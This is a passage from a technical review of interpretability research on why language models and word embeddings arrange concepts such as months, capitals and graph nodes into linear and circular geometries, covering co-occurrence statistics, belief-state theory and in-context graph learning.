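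The two results also concern different kinds of linearity. Jiang and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no concept has a consistent direction at the model's final layer, whereas an LRE starts from a middle layer and has to produce the right object out of many.

### Frequency as a cause

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) presents the frequency result as a boundary condition for linear representations. The evidence is correlational, and Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions without retraining models on altered text.

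Any causal effect must run from frequency to linearity, since a model's geometry cannot affect text written before the model existed. Lu and colleagues speculate that linear relations are easier to learn from few examples, which might explain why models answer questions about them more accurately, but not why their pairs are more common.

A more serious possibility is that the type of relation affects both frequency and linearity. Texts often mention countries with their main cities, and there are few countries to tell apart. Texts less often mention celebrities with their parents or companies with their chief executives, and each of these relations has hundreds of possible answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that so many answers may be too hard to encode linearly at a single layer. In that case, the relation between companies and their chief executives would score low on linearity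 however often it appeared in the text.

The closest study to a replication found weaker support. Rohweder and colleagues measured the faithfulness of 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B and compared it with document counts from the model's training data. The rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.46 for pair counts, 0.57 for object counts and 0.14 for subject counts. Frequency still matters, but pair counts are no longer the best predictor. The comparison with the original result is imperfect because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality and used a somewhat different set of relations.

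Another measure predicted faithfulness better than any count. They computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" and checked how highly the resulting map ranked the answer the model would later give. This measure uses no information about the relation, yet its correlation with faithfulness was 0.74, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. They conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject already evokes the answer. This may be compatible with the frequency explanation, since a subject could evoke an answer because the two often occur together.

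Correlations across so few relations are fragile. Two relations whose answers are years first appeared to have perfect faithfulness, but only because the first token of each answer was a blank space. Without correcting this error, the correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

Comparing common and rare subjects within the same relation is more informative. Rohweder and colleagues did this, in effect, when they added 13 less common countries to nine from the original collection. The model itself gave the correct capital for all 22 countries. The LRE got seven of the original nine right but only five of the 13 additions, for which it sometimes gave the name of the country or a famous city elsewhere, such as Paris for Morocco. Frequency would produce this pattern, but chance alone would give a gap at least this large in the same direction about 8 per cent of the time.

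A decisive experiment would train otherwise identical models on texts that mention the same facts different numbers of times. No such experiment with LREs appears to have been published. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) comes closest, with a controlled study that trained GPT-2 small further on synthetic facts. The model's accuracy at inverting relations rose from 6 to 38 per cent over the first 30,000 training samples and reached 99 per cent at 50,000, but accuracy alone does not show whether the relations became linear.

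Anyone running such an experiment would also have to decide which text to vary. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the linear map for each relation to the subjects of other relations, mainly in GPT-J. Used this way, several maps gave the right answer more than 70 per cent of the time. For instance, the maps from capitals to countries and from foods to countries both seem to extract a general association with a country.

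Rohweder and colleagues found similar overlap when they exchanged parts of two LREs. They kept the constant b from the LRE for capitals but replaced its matrix W with the one for largest cities. The modified LRE still produced the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, as many as before, although the capital is not the largest city in any of these countries. The constant alone produced no correct capitals. So b appears to select the relation, while W carries information about the country that both relations use. Text about a country's largest city may therefore help a model form the linear map to its capital, even if the text never mentions the capital.

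## Whether a word's own co-occurrences are needed to place it

In published tests on word embeddings, the parallelogram that includes "king" and "queen" and the circle formed by the months mostly survive when the co-occurrences between those words are removed. Either pair counts don't explain the geometry, or the counts of many other pairs contain the same information. The evidence favours the second explanation, although only one of the studies retrained a model on altered text.

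### Removing sentences and retraining

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, started with about 106 million sentences of web text. For each of 26 relations, such as country to capital, they removed every sentence that contained a listed pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal. They then trained a new 300-dimensional word2vec embedding on the remaining sentences.

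Removing sentences also leaves fewer examples of each word, so in a second version the researchers replaced each removed sentence with two new ones, each containing one word of the pair. They also ran a stricter form of both versions that applied to any sentence with two words from the relation's list, such as Lisbon and France. The table gives the percentage of analogies each embedding solved.

| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Pairs replaced | Any two listed words removed | Any two listed words replaced |
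|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Cities and US states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Names and occupations | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Average, 6 relations from Mikolov and colleagues | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Average, 20 relations from a later test set | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

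Average accuracy fell only moderately, and repeating the experiment on Wikipedia gave similar results. For names and occupations, most of the loss under the strictest removal came from having less text about each word, since replacement sentences restored much of the accuracy. Chiang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often a pair had co-occurred and how much accuracy it lost, 0.11 on average and 0.32 for family words. The correlation should have been stronger if sentences containing the pair were the main source of an analogy.

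Capitals are the clearest exception. Accuracy fell by more than a third, and replacement sentences hardly helped, so the deleted pairs mattered here. Many of the errors were near misses. In the analogy for Spain's capital, Madrid came fifth, and the top two answers were Barcelona and Valencia. One likely reason is that the filter removed sentences linking Madrid to Spain but kept those linking Barcelona to Spain.

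Chiang and colleagues' plot of countries and capitals looked much the same after the removal. They suggest that an embedding learns features of each word separately. Madrid still appears in text about government buildings, busy cities and Europe, and these features place it near other capitals. Sentences that mention both Madrid and "Spanish" also stayed in the corpus.

### Editing the table

The other two tests changed the co-occurrence table directly. Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for all the pairs in a family of analogies to zero in Wikipedia's PMI table, as if those words co-occurred only as often as chance predicts. Accuracy hardly changed, except in embeddings with many dimensions, where the analogies eventually failed.

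Their attribute model accounts for both results. In the earlier example, eight attributes with a strength of 0.5 give 256 words and an eigenvalue of 141 for each attribute. Deleting all 128 pairs of words that differ only in gender removes one entry of about 2.1 from each row of the PMI table. Korchinski and colleagues bound the change in any eigenvalue by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the table's entries, which is 34. The true limit is only 2.1, because just one entry changes in each row, so the eight attributes keep eigenvalues between 138 and 143.

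The deletion does raise 127 other eigenvalues from zero to 2.1. These belong to the modes that combine gender with other attributes. An eight-dimensional embedding leaves these modes out, but a larger one starts to include them. In simulations with attributes of varying strength, the analogies were perfect at eight dimensions and got worse at high dimensions, whether the deleted pairs were for the strongest attribute or the weakest.

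In their table for 25,000 Wikipedia words, Karkada and colleagues set P(i,j) equal to P(i)P(j) for every pair of months, which makes the 144 month-month entries of M* zero. They then built a 1,000-dimensional embedding. The months still formed a circle in calendar order ("May" was again left out of the principal components). The inner products between months were also close to the original entries of M*, although the embedding had been fitted to zeros.

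The paper's abstract describes this test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed only the co-occurrence table. A sentence that mentions December and January may also mention snow, so removing it would weaken the link between December and snow, which the edited table leaves intact. The experiment therefore shows the month result only for the edited table, though the result would probably carry over to retraining, given what happened with analogies.

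### One season behind many words

Karkada and colleagues attribute the surviving circle to a latent variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once. The months also co-occur with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach", so their positions do not depend only on their co-occurrences with one another.

In the model, every seasonal word i has a time of year tᵢ at which it is most common. At time t, its probability is

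P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at zero, falls steadily towards the opposite season and averages zero over the year. Suppose that, once we know the season, two words occur independently of each other. Their co-occurrence probability is then the average of P(i | t)P(j | t) over the year. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The two that contain a single g average to zero, which leaves

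P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over all times u. The PMI is the logarithm of 1 + K, so it depends only on the seasonal gap between the words. The earlier derivation of the circle assumed this translation symmetry for the months. Here it follows from the shared season, and it holds for every seasonal word.

For example, let g be a cosine with amplitude 0.5, so that a word is 50 per cent more common than average at its peak and 50 per cent less common six months later. K is then a cosine with amplitude 0.125. The co-occurrence ratio is 1.125 for two words with the same peak and 0.875 for two words with peaks six months apart. These associations are weak, but a large vocabulary contains many of them.

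### Why 144 entries are too few

The eigenmodes of the seasonal table are waves, as they were for the months alone, but each wave now spans all N seasonal words. Each eigenvalue is a sum over the words, so doubling the number of words doubles every eigenvalue and every gap between eigenvalues. The deleted block has 144 entries regardless of the number of words.

Two theorems turn this into a guarantee. Both use the norm of the change, which for a symmetric table is the size of its largest eigenvalue, ignoring the sign. Weyl's inequality states that no eigenvalue moves by more than this norm. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector turns. In the version given by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the sine of the angle is at most

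2 × (norm of the change) / (gap to the nearest other eigenvalue).

The sine and cosine waves of a given frequency have equal eigenvalues, so for either wave alone the gap is zero and the formula gives no limit. Yu and colleagues also prove a version for the plane that the two waves span. That version is enough, because any turn within the plane only rotates the circle.

In the cosine example, K has height κ. The once-a-year waves have an eigenvalue of κN/2, all other eigenvalues are close to zero, and the block of months has a norm of 6κ. κ therefore cancels, so the limit on the sine of the angle is about 34/N. The table compares this limit with an exact calculation for an embedding that keeps only the two strongest modes, assuming the other seasonal words are spread evenly over the year. The last column gives the inner products between months as a share of their values before the deletion.

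| Seasonal words besides the months | Largest turn the theorem allows | Inner products recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No limit | 42% |
| 100 | 18° | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1.9° | 98% |

The guarantee requires hundreds of seasonal words, but with only ten, the months still keep their order and even spacing on a smaller circle. This is because each month's associations with the other seasonal words still follow a cosine, which is enough to determine that month's direction.

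The months can lose their circular arrangement even when the plane turns only slightly, because they are only 12 entries in a very long pattern. For example, also deleting every co-occurrence between a month and the 1,000 other seasonal words would remove the circle completely but turn the plane by only about 6 degrees. When only the co-occurrences among the months are deleted, the turn shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the months' share of the pattern shrinks only as 1/√N. The months therefore keep their places on the circle if the vocabulary is large enough.

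### Ten seasonal words and seventeen numbers

Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation by cutting the Wikipedia table down to the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month–month entries still at zero. The months came out in the right order. The order was lost when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The model predicts this, because the months' associations with these numbers show no seasonal pattern. The result also shows that not every set of extra words recovers the order.

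To find more seasonal words, they compared every word in the vocabulary with the embeddings of the twelve months and ranked words by how strongly they were associated with one part of the year. The top 100 gave a very accurate reconstruction. This method favours the result because it selects words already known to line up with the months. But adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly and from a higher starting level. Seasonal information therefore seems to be spread thinly across much of the vocabulary.

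With the top seasonal words, the remaining mismatch between the original and reconstructed shapes fell roughly as 1/√H, where H is the number of words. Independent errors average out at this rate, so the circle's accuracy may depend more on noise in the counts than on the deleted block.

### What filtering text can change

The protection depends on how many other words share the latent variable. Thousands of words may vary with the season, but far fewer distinguish Madrid from Barcelona, which may be another reason capitals were affected more than most relations. The protection also depends on the number of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues derive their result for a fixed number of dimensions in a growing vocabulary. Weaker modes have smaller eigenvalues with smaller gaps between them, so a deletion can rearrange them even if it doesn't change the strongest modes.

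Filtering text to remove every direct link between two concepts may leave their arrangement in the representation almost intact. In the example with 1,000 other seasonal words, erasing the circle would mean changing 12,000 further pairs, most of which have no obvious connection with the calendar. A filter that searches for sentences containing two months would miss nearly all of them.

Retraining experiments on language models support the same conclusion, though they measured grammar rather than geometry. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on text with particular grammatical constructions removed. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, lost little accuracy on the missing constructions.

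Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that make this possible. They trained small transformers (about 67 million parameters) on Wikipedia and estimated how much each training sentence contributed to the models' performance on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus) and retrained from scratch. For every phenomenon and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed similar sentences at random. The median difference was 12 percentage points.

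Five phenomena had enough direct examples for a comparison, and removing 60,000 of those lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect sentences. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the direct examples were a random sample and many others stayed in the corpus. It still suggests that a filter should select sentences by their estimated influence rather than by the words they contain. Such a filter can also be fairly precise. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

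## Whether pair counts are enough to explain large language models

Word2vec can learn only from pair counts, but a large language model can also use word order, grammar and combinations of many words. Its representations of the months may form a circle because pair counts still dominate what it learns, or because any good predictor of text would represent them that way. The two explanations lead to mostly the same predictions for single words, but to different ones for longer contexts and for data whose structure does not show up in pairs.

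### Predicted shapes in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues tested their symmetry theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each representation. They took the representation of the last token in prompts such as "In the year 1776" and "The location of the US state New York". They fitted the theory's kernel to Wikipedia counts and predicted the curves without using any data from Gemma. The months formed a circle and the years an open, rippling curve, much as predicted. For the US states, they also tested EmbeddingGemma, a model with 308 million parameters that turns a whole text into a single vector. In both models, the leading components they plotted vary slowly across the map.

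The agreement is visual, and both models come from the same family. Karkada and colleagues extracted representations after every layer of Gemma 2 2B but do not specify which layer their main plots show. Some of the structure reflects how Gemma's text is split into tokens rather than time or place. Each digit of a year is a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others, and the researchers left that component out of the plots.

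In Gemma, the word "May" lines up with the other months only when the prompt shows that it is a month. A word embedding cannot use context this way. On its own, "May" stayed off the circle formed by the other months in every layer. When the same introductory words came before each month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

Adding up the vectors of the words in the prompt could not have this effect. The twelve prompts differ only in their last word, so the shared words would shift every month by the same amount and leave the distances between months unchanged. Gemma therefore has to change "May" differently from "June". Yet the shape it approaches is the one that pair counts predict for months without a second meaning. Pair counts may therefore describe the shape the model ends up with, if we count senses rather than spellings. The theory does not explain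 how the model separates the senses, a limitation that Karkada and colleagues acknowledge.

### Short correlations first

The order in which networks learn is one reason to expect pair counts to matter even in a model that can learn much more. Karkada and colleagues cite three works for the claim that networks learn correlations among a few tokens before correlations among many: *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired by deep neural networks* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024), *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende and colleagues, 2024) and *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero and colleagues, 2025). The last is about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

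If later learning builds on earlier learning, the shapes that pair counts produce could survive in the finished model. This is an inference, because a model might learn the pair counts first and rearrange its representations afterwards.

### What a good predictor has to remember

The rival explanation starts from the task, which is to predict the future from the past as well as possible. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists first developed for chaotic systems, to determine what a system must retain from the past to do this.

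Suppose a hidden Markov process generates the data. At each step, the process moves at random among several hidden states and emits a token. An observer who sees only the tokens cannot be sure of the current state. At best, the observer can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every token. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state.

Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. According to its transition matrices, the process stays where it is with a probability of 0.9 and moves to each other state with a probability of 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with a probability of 0.85, and each of the other two with a probability of 0.075. If η is the row of current probabilities and T(x) is the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another while emitting x, the update is

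η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

At the start, each state has a probability of one-third. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose that the second token is B:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After the hidden move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
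| Belief after A and B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The third row sums to 0.163, the probability of seeing B after A. Dividing the third row by this sum gives the last row. If the tokens had come in the opposite order, the result would have been (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). Counts that ignore order treat the two sequences as the same, even though the correct predictions for them differ.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one of the three possibilities. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller region, pulled towards one corner. The set of beliefs an observer can reach is therefore a fractal made of three shrunken, distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on. We can compute this fractal without looking at any network.

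### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per representation on sequences from Mess3. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from its final-layer representations to the true beliefs. The mapped representations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which is a typical error of roughly 0.02 in a triangle whose corners are 1.4 apart.

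A flexible enough probe could produce a fractal from almost any data, so the result needed controls. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the rest. Shuffling the beliefs among the contexts made the fitted map send every representation to the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved during training as the model's predictions got better.

Their second process, a harder test for pair counts, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1, and then repeats. Any two tokens are independent, so every co-occurrence ratio is 1. PMI and M* are therefore zero everywhere and predict no shape. But an optimal observer, who must also work out where each group of three begins, passes through 36 belief states.

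Distances between the transformer's representations of those 36 states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95. Distances between next-token predictions gave an R² of only 0.31, because many of the states imply the same next token and differ only in what comes later. Keeping such states apart helps the model because the difference will eventually affect a token it has to predict.

This second result is less secure than the first. The full arrangement appeared only when the researchers joined the representations from all the layers into one long vector. That gives the linear map more inputs to fit, and Shai and colleagues describe the shuffling and held-out tests only for Mess3. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore requires the information but not this particular geometry,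 and the linear arrangement reflects the solution that training finds.

The study also did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out the updates. The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A process that generates ordinary language would have far more hidden states than a model has dimensions, so the model would have to compress its beliefs. The theory does not determine what the model would discard.

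### Why both explanations give a circle of months

In Karkada and colleagues' seasonal model, word i has the probability P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)) at time of year t. Consider a reader who sees this one word and had no idea of the season before. By Bayes' rule, each time of year is now 1 + g(t − tᵢ) times as likely as it was. Multiplying the factors for two words and averaging over the year gives

1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ),

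which is exactly their co-occurrence ratio.

In this model, the table of pair counts is also a table of inner products between belief states. How often the months occur together and what each month reveals about the season therefore explain their circular arrangement equally well, so the circle in Gemma is not evidence for one explanation over the other. This equivalence requires that the reader has seen only one word and that the season is all that links the two words.

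### Five processes in one stream

In a follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied compression. They ran five small processes in parallel, three of them copies of Mess3, and gave each combination of the five outputs its own token. There were 432 tokens, and a token such as 347 carried no sign that it stood for five separate outputs.

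Representing beliefs about one process takes two dimensions, so tracking the five separately takes 10, while tracking every joint combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In a transformer with 120 dimensions, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, whereas joint tracking would have taken 135. Models with 480 dimensions, which had room for the full joint version, gave similar results. The parts of the representation for the five processes were also nearly perpendicular to one another.

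The same division was already present in the token embeddings, which had about 12 significant dimensions, as pair counts predict. Because the processes are independent, the co-occurrence ratio of two tokens is a product of five factors, as in Korchinski and colleagues' attribute model, and its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Three of the outputs have three possible values and contribute at most two modes each. The other two have four possible values and contribute at most three each, which gives a maximum of 12 modes, apart from a constant mode. The pair-count theory is therefore a good guide to the token embeddings in this experiment, but it does not predict the beliefs in later layers, which depend on the whole sequence.

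The researchers then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. Because an observer cannot tell which tokens are random, its beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, and tracking them separately loses information. The models still compressed their representations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. In models trained with a lot of noise, the representations later expanded, as continued training rewarded more accurate predictions. So for part of training the geometry was simpler than optimal prediction requires, which fits the idea that networks learn simple structure first.

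Shai and colleagues used processes in which each belief corresponds to exactly one next-token distribution, so their experiment, unlike the three-bit task, cannot show whether a model retains information about tokens beyond the next one. All the data were synthetic, and the extension to large language models is still a conjecture.

### A map learned from single edges

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data consisting only of pairs. Each pair was an edge of a graph, with one node as the prompt and a neighbouring node as the answer. In transformers, in Mamba (a different sequence architecture) and in simpler networks, the vectors for the nodes came to reflect the layout of the whole graph, including the distances between nodes that never appeared together. This happened even though a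 model could store the same facts in a lookup table, with arbitrary vectors for the nodes and a weight matrix that records which ones are linked.

Their main test used graphs in which many paths of equal length lead out from one central node. Even when trained on edges alone, a transformer gave the first and last nodes of a path more similar vectors than it gave nodes on different paths. The researchers also trained models on 75 per cent of the paths to name the first step from the centre towards a given endpoint. On the remaining paths, accuracy reached 100 per cent in some graphs, which had up to 50,000 nodes and paths of up to 10 steps. If the model stored the edges in a lookup table, it would have to trace a path back one edge at a time with no feedback on the intermediate steps, which should be very hard to learn.

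Pair counts do contain the layout. For 12 nodes in a ring, the table of edges has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair, whether the nodes are two steps apart or six. If we keep only the slowest pair of waves among the table's eigenmodes, the inner products between nodes fall with distance around the ring. Relative to their largest value, they are 0.87 for neighbours, 0.5 at two steps, 0 at three and −1 at six.

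It is less clear why a network would discard the weaker modes. In the squared-error theory of word embeddings, a model keeps only the strongest modes if it has too few dimensions or if training stops early. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, and no penalty on large weights. It still converged to a few leading eigenvectors, two for a ring. They used cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, and can only partly explain why it has this effect. The effect was weaker in deeper networks, perhaps because they also store some edges as a lookup table.

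The experiments tested several simpler explanations for the geometry. The same networks could learn the lookup table with their node vectors frozen, so they were not short of capacity. In small graphs, the lookup table formed within about two training steps and the geometry took about 100, so the geometry was not easier to find. For sparse graphs such as rings, the geometry is also not much more compact than the lookup table. These results weaken the argument from learning order, because a network can learn every pair long before its vectors take the shape that the pairs imply.

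Sometimes the layout also had a zigzag, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. In the ring of 12, this corresponds to the wave that alternates between +1 and −1, whose eigenvalue is −2. A model with one vector per node and no layers in between cannot represent a wave with a negative eigenvalue, but deeper models and models with two vectors per node can. Adding an edge from every node to itself raises all the eigenvalues by 1, which weakens the alternating wave and strengthens the slow ones. In the experiments, adding these edges usually removed the zigzag.

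Optimal prediction doesn't explain the layout either. The current node determines its possible successors, and nodes three steps apart on the ring share no more successors than nodes six steps apart. Predicting the next node perfectly therefore doesn't require placing the first pair closer together.

### Circles that depend on width, and circles without correlations

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied nonlinear networks that have to represent more words than they have dimensions. The networks are autoencoders that compress and then reconstruct a list of which words, out of 10,000, occur in a Wikipedia passage. Because the words have to share dimensions, each one affects the reconstruction of others. The paper shows that this interference, which earlier work treated as noise the network has to filter out, can help when words tend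 to occur together. For example, "December" in a passage strengthens the reconstruction of "Christmas". Arranging words by co-occurrence therefore improves reconstruction, and the months form a circle.

However, the circle depended on the network's width. In a simplified test, a nonlinear autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged 12 artificial features with circular correlations in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave them directions perpendicular to each other. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, the months also lost their order as the width increased, but Roman numerals were still in order at a width where the months were not.

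A penalty on large weights favours representations in which words share dimensions. The squared weights sum to d if each of d words has its own direction of length 1, but only to m if all the words are projected onto m shared dimensions. Adding such a penalty brought back clusters of related words that had faded at 800 dimensions.

The same pair counts can therefore produce different shapes. In the theory of word2vec-like models, extra dimensions add finer modes but never remove the circle. The difference probably comes from the task. An autoencoder has to reproduce each word, and it can do this perfectly by giving each word a separate direction once it has enough dimensions. Language models have a different task and far fewer dimensions relative to their vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, so its circle of months may never break up.

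Prieto and colleagues also describe a circle that correlated inputs cannot explain. Small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, arrange the numbers in a circle even though every pair of numbers occurs equally often. The sines and cosines of the numbers' positions on the clock are useful for computing the sum. When the researchers removed the directions that encode them, accuracy fell from 100 to 3 per cent. When they kept only those directions, accuracy was 94 per cent.

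In a similar experiment, a network learned which direction one US city lies from another, for 1,000 cities and with no pair repeated. A linear probe then predicted the locations of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98. This is weaker evidence against pair counts, because counts of how often each city appears with each answer still contain a rough map. Seattle, for instance, is north-west of nearly every other city. By contrast, in a complete table of modular sums, every number appears equally often with every other number and with every answer, so only combinations of two numbers and their answer carry information. The same is true of the three-bit process, because its third bit is the sum of the first two modulo 2.

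Both cases are artificial. They show that a network can form shapes that pair counts do not contain. In ordinary text, however, the months have strong pair correlations, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a language model does not use them.

### Hierarchies

The pair-count theory does not yet explain how real language models represent categories within categories. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch, 2025) reports geometric structure for hierarchical attributes, which Karkada and colleagues say remains unexplained. Prieto and colleagues note that categories in that work form polytopes, shapes with flat sides and corners such as triangles and pyramids.

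A table of which words can follow which contexts could be a starting point. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's artificial sentences about organisms, contexts that describe animals all share a sign on the first component. Contexts that describe mammals also share a sign on a second component, and those that describe cats share a sign on a third as well. Each narrower category therefore occupies part of the broader category's region.

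Their table uses whole contexts and so contains more than pair counts, but it discards the probabilities. In Mess3, every token can follow every context, so with enough data the table would have no variation and would predict no shape, whereas Shai and colleagues found a fractal. This limits the scope of the result based on the table but does not refute it, because that result describes models at the end of very long training on a different kind of data.

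### How to separate the two explanations

The two accounts agree about single month names but differ in the other three cases below:

| Data | Pair counts predict | Optimal prediction requires | Networks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single month names | Circle | Circle, if months reveal the season | Circle |
| Mess3, A then B or B then A | Same point, if the vectors are added | Different points | Different points |
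| Three-bit process | No shape | 36 belief states | 36 belief states |
| Edges of a ring | Circle plus finer waves | No global layout | Circle |

Each account has a success the other lacks, but the pair-count account specifies more about the geometry. It predicts the relative sizes of the waves in a circle or curve. The belief account fits a linear map from representations to beliefs, and that map can stretch or flatten a shape, so a good fit does not test those sizes.

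A cleaner comparison would use two artificial corpora with identical pair counts when word order is ignored. In both, a hidden season drifts through the year, and each word is typical of one part of it. The season always moves forwards in the first corpus, but in the second it moves backwards in half of the documents. Both accounts predict a circle for single words in either corpus. But a good predictor of the second corpus also has to infer which way the season is moving. Its representation of "December" should then depend on whether "November" or "January" came before, and a linear probe should be able to recover the direction from it. If so, pair counts are not enough to explain the representations of words in context, even if they give the right circle for words on their own.

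For natural text, researchers could train one copy of a language model on ordinary passages and another on the same passages with the words in random order. Shuffling doesn't change pair counts taken over whole passages. They could then compare the sizes of the waves in the two models' representations of months and years. Similar sizes would mean that these shapes depend little on word order, and a large difference would mean that prediction adds something missing from the pair counts. Shuffling also preserves which groups of three or more words share a passage, so this experiment would not test whether those larger groups matter. Testing that would require artificial text that matches the original only in its pair counts.

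## The case that a language model builds new geometry from its prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations") that when an experimenter places words on a grid at random, the representations of those words in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, come to form the same grid. This arrangement must come from the prompt, because the words were placed at random. They argue that the model reorganises its representations to match the structure in the prompt, and that this allows it to predict the next word.

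### Sixteen words and a walk

In the main version of graph tracing, 16 common words with no obvious connection, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", fill a 4 by 4 grid. The prompt is a random walk in which each step goes to a word directly above, below or beside the current one, so it might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model is given only this sequence. "Opera" is at the right-hand edge of the grid, with "egg" above it, "mango" below it and "plane" to its left. These three are the valid next words, and the model's accuracy is the total probability it gives to them.

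Park and colleagues also used a ring of 10 fruits and vegetables and a hexagonal lattice of 30 words. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of following a walk.

To see how the model arranged the words, the researchers averaged each word's representations at one layer over the last 50 tokens of the prompt. Because 50 tokens contain each of 16 words only about three times on average, and may miss some, the researchers ran one prompt starting from each word. They then computed the principal components of the averages.

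At layer 26 of 32, the grid took shape in the first two components as the prompt grew from 200 to 1,400 tokens. The ring also appeared, depending on the layer. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their usual meanings would suggest. By about layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, as the ring required, and longer prompts made this clearer. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a grid task, where longer prompts rearranged the middle and late layers but not the early ones, and the late layers matched the grid best.

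### Other models and other graphs

Park and colleagues found similar results in four more small open-weight models: Llama-3.2-1B, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest, the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and three sizes of Gemma 3, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. Distances between representations generally matched distances on the graph more closely as prompts got longer, but in some combinations of model and graph the match formed early and then deteriorated.

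A linear probe can detect the graph after much shorter walks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models walks of 48 to 80 steps on five kinds of graph, with nodes labelled by fruit names. They fitted a linear map that projects the representations onto two or four dimensions and places neighbours close together. On held-out prompts, this map distinguished neighbouring pairs from other pairs much better than chance.

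The map of the words has no fixed location inside the model. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a blog post by jackransome, describes an informal replication on Llama-3.1-8B that compared the planes of the first two components across repeated runs. The planes were very similar when the words and their positions stayed the same, but almost unrelated when the same words changed places.

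Park and colleagues also cite experiments in which people viewed sequences of images that followed walks through a network. Brain scans showed a structured representation of the network in the hippocampal–entorhinal cortex.

### A shuffled week

Most of these experiments use words with no strong relation to one another. Park and colleagues also placed the seven days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, linking days that are not adjacent in the calendar. Llama-3.1-8B already represents the days in a circle from training, and the shuffled ring was meant to conflict with it.

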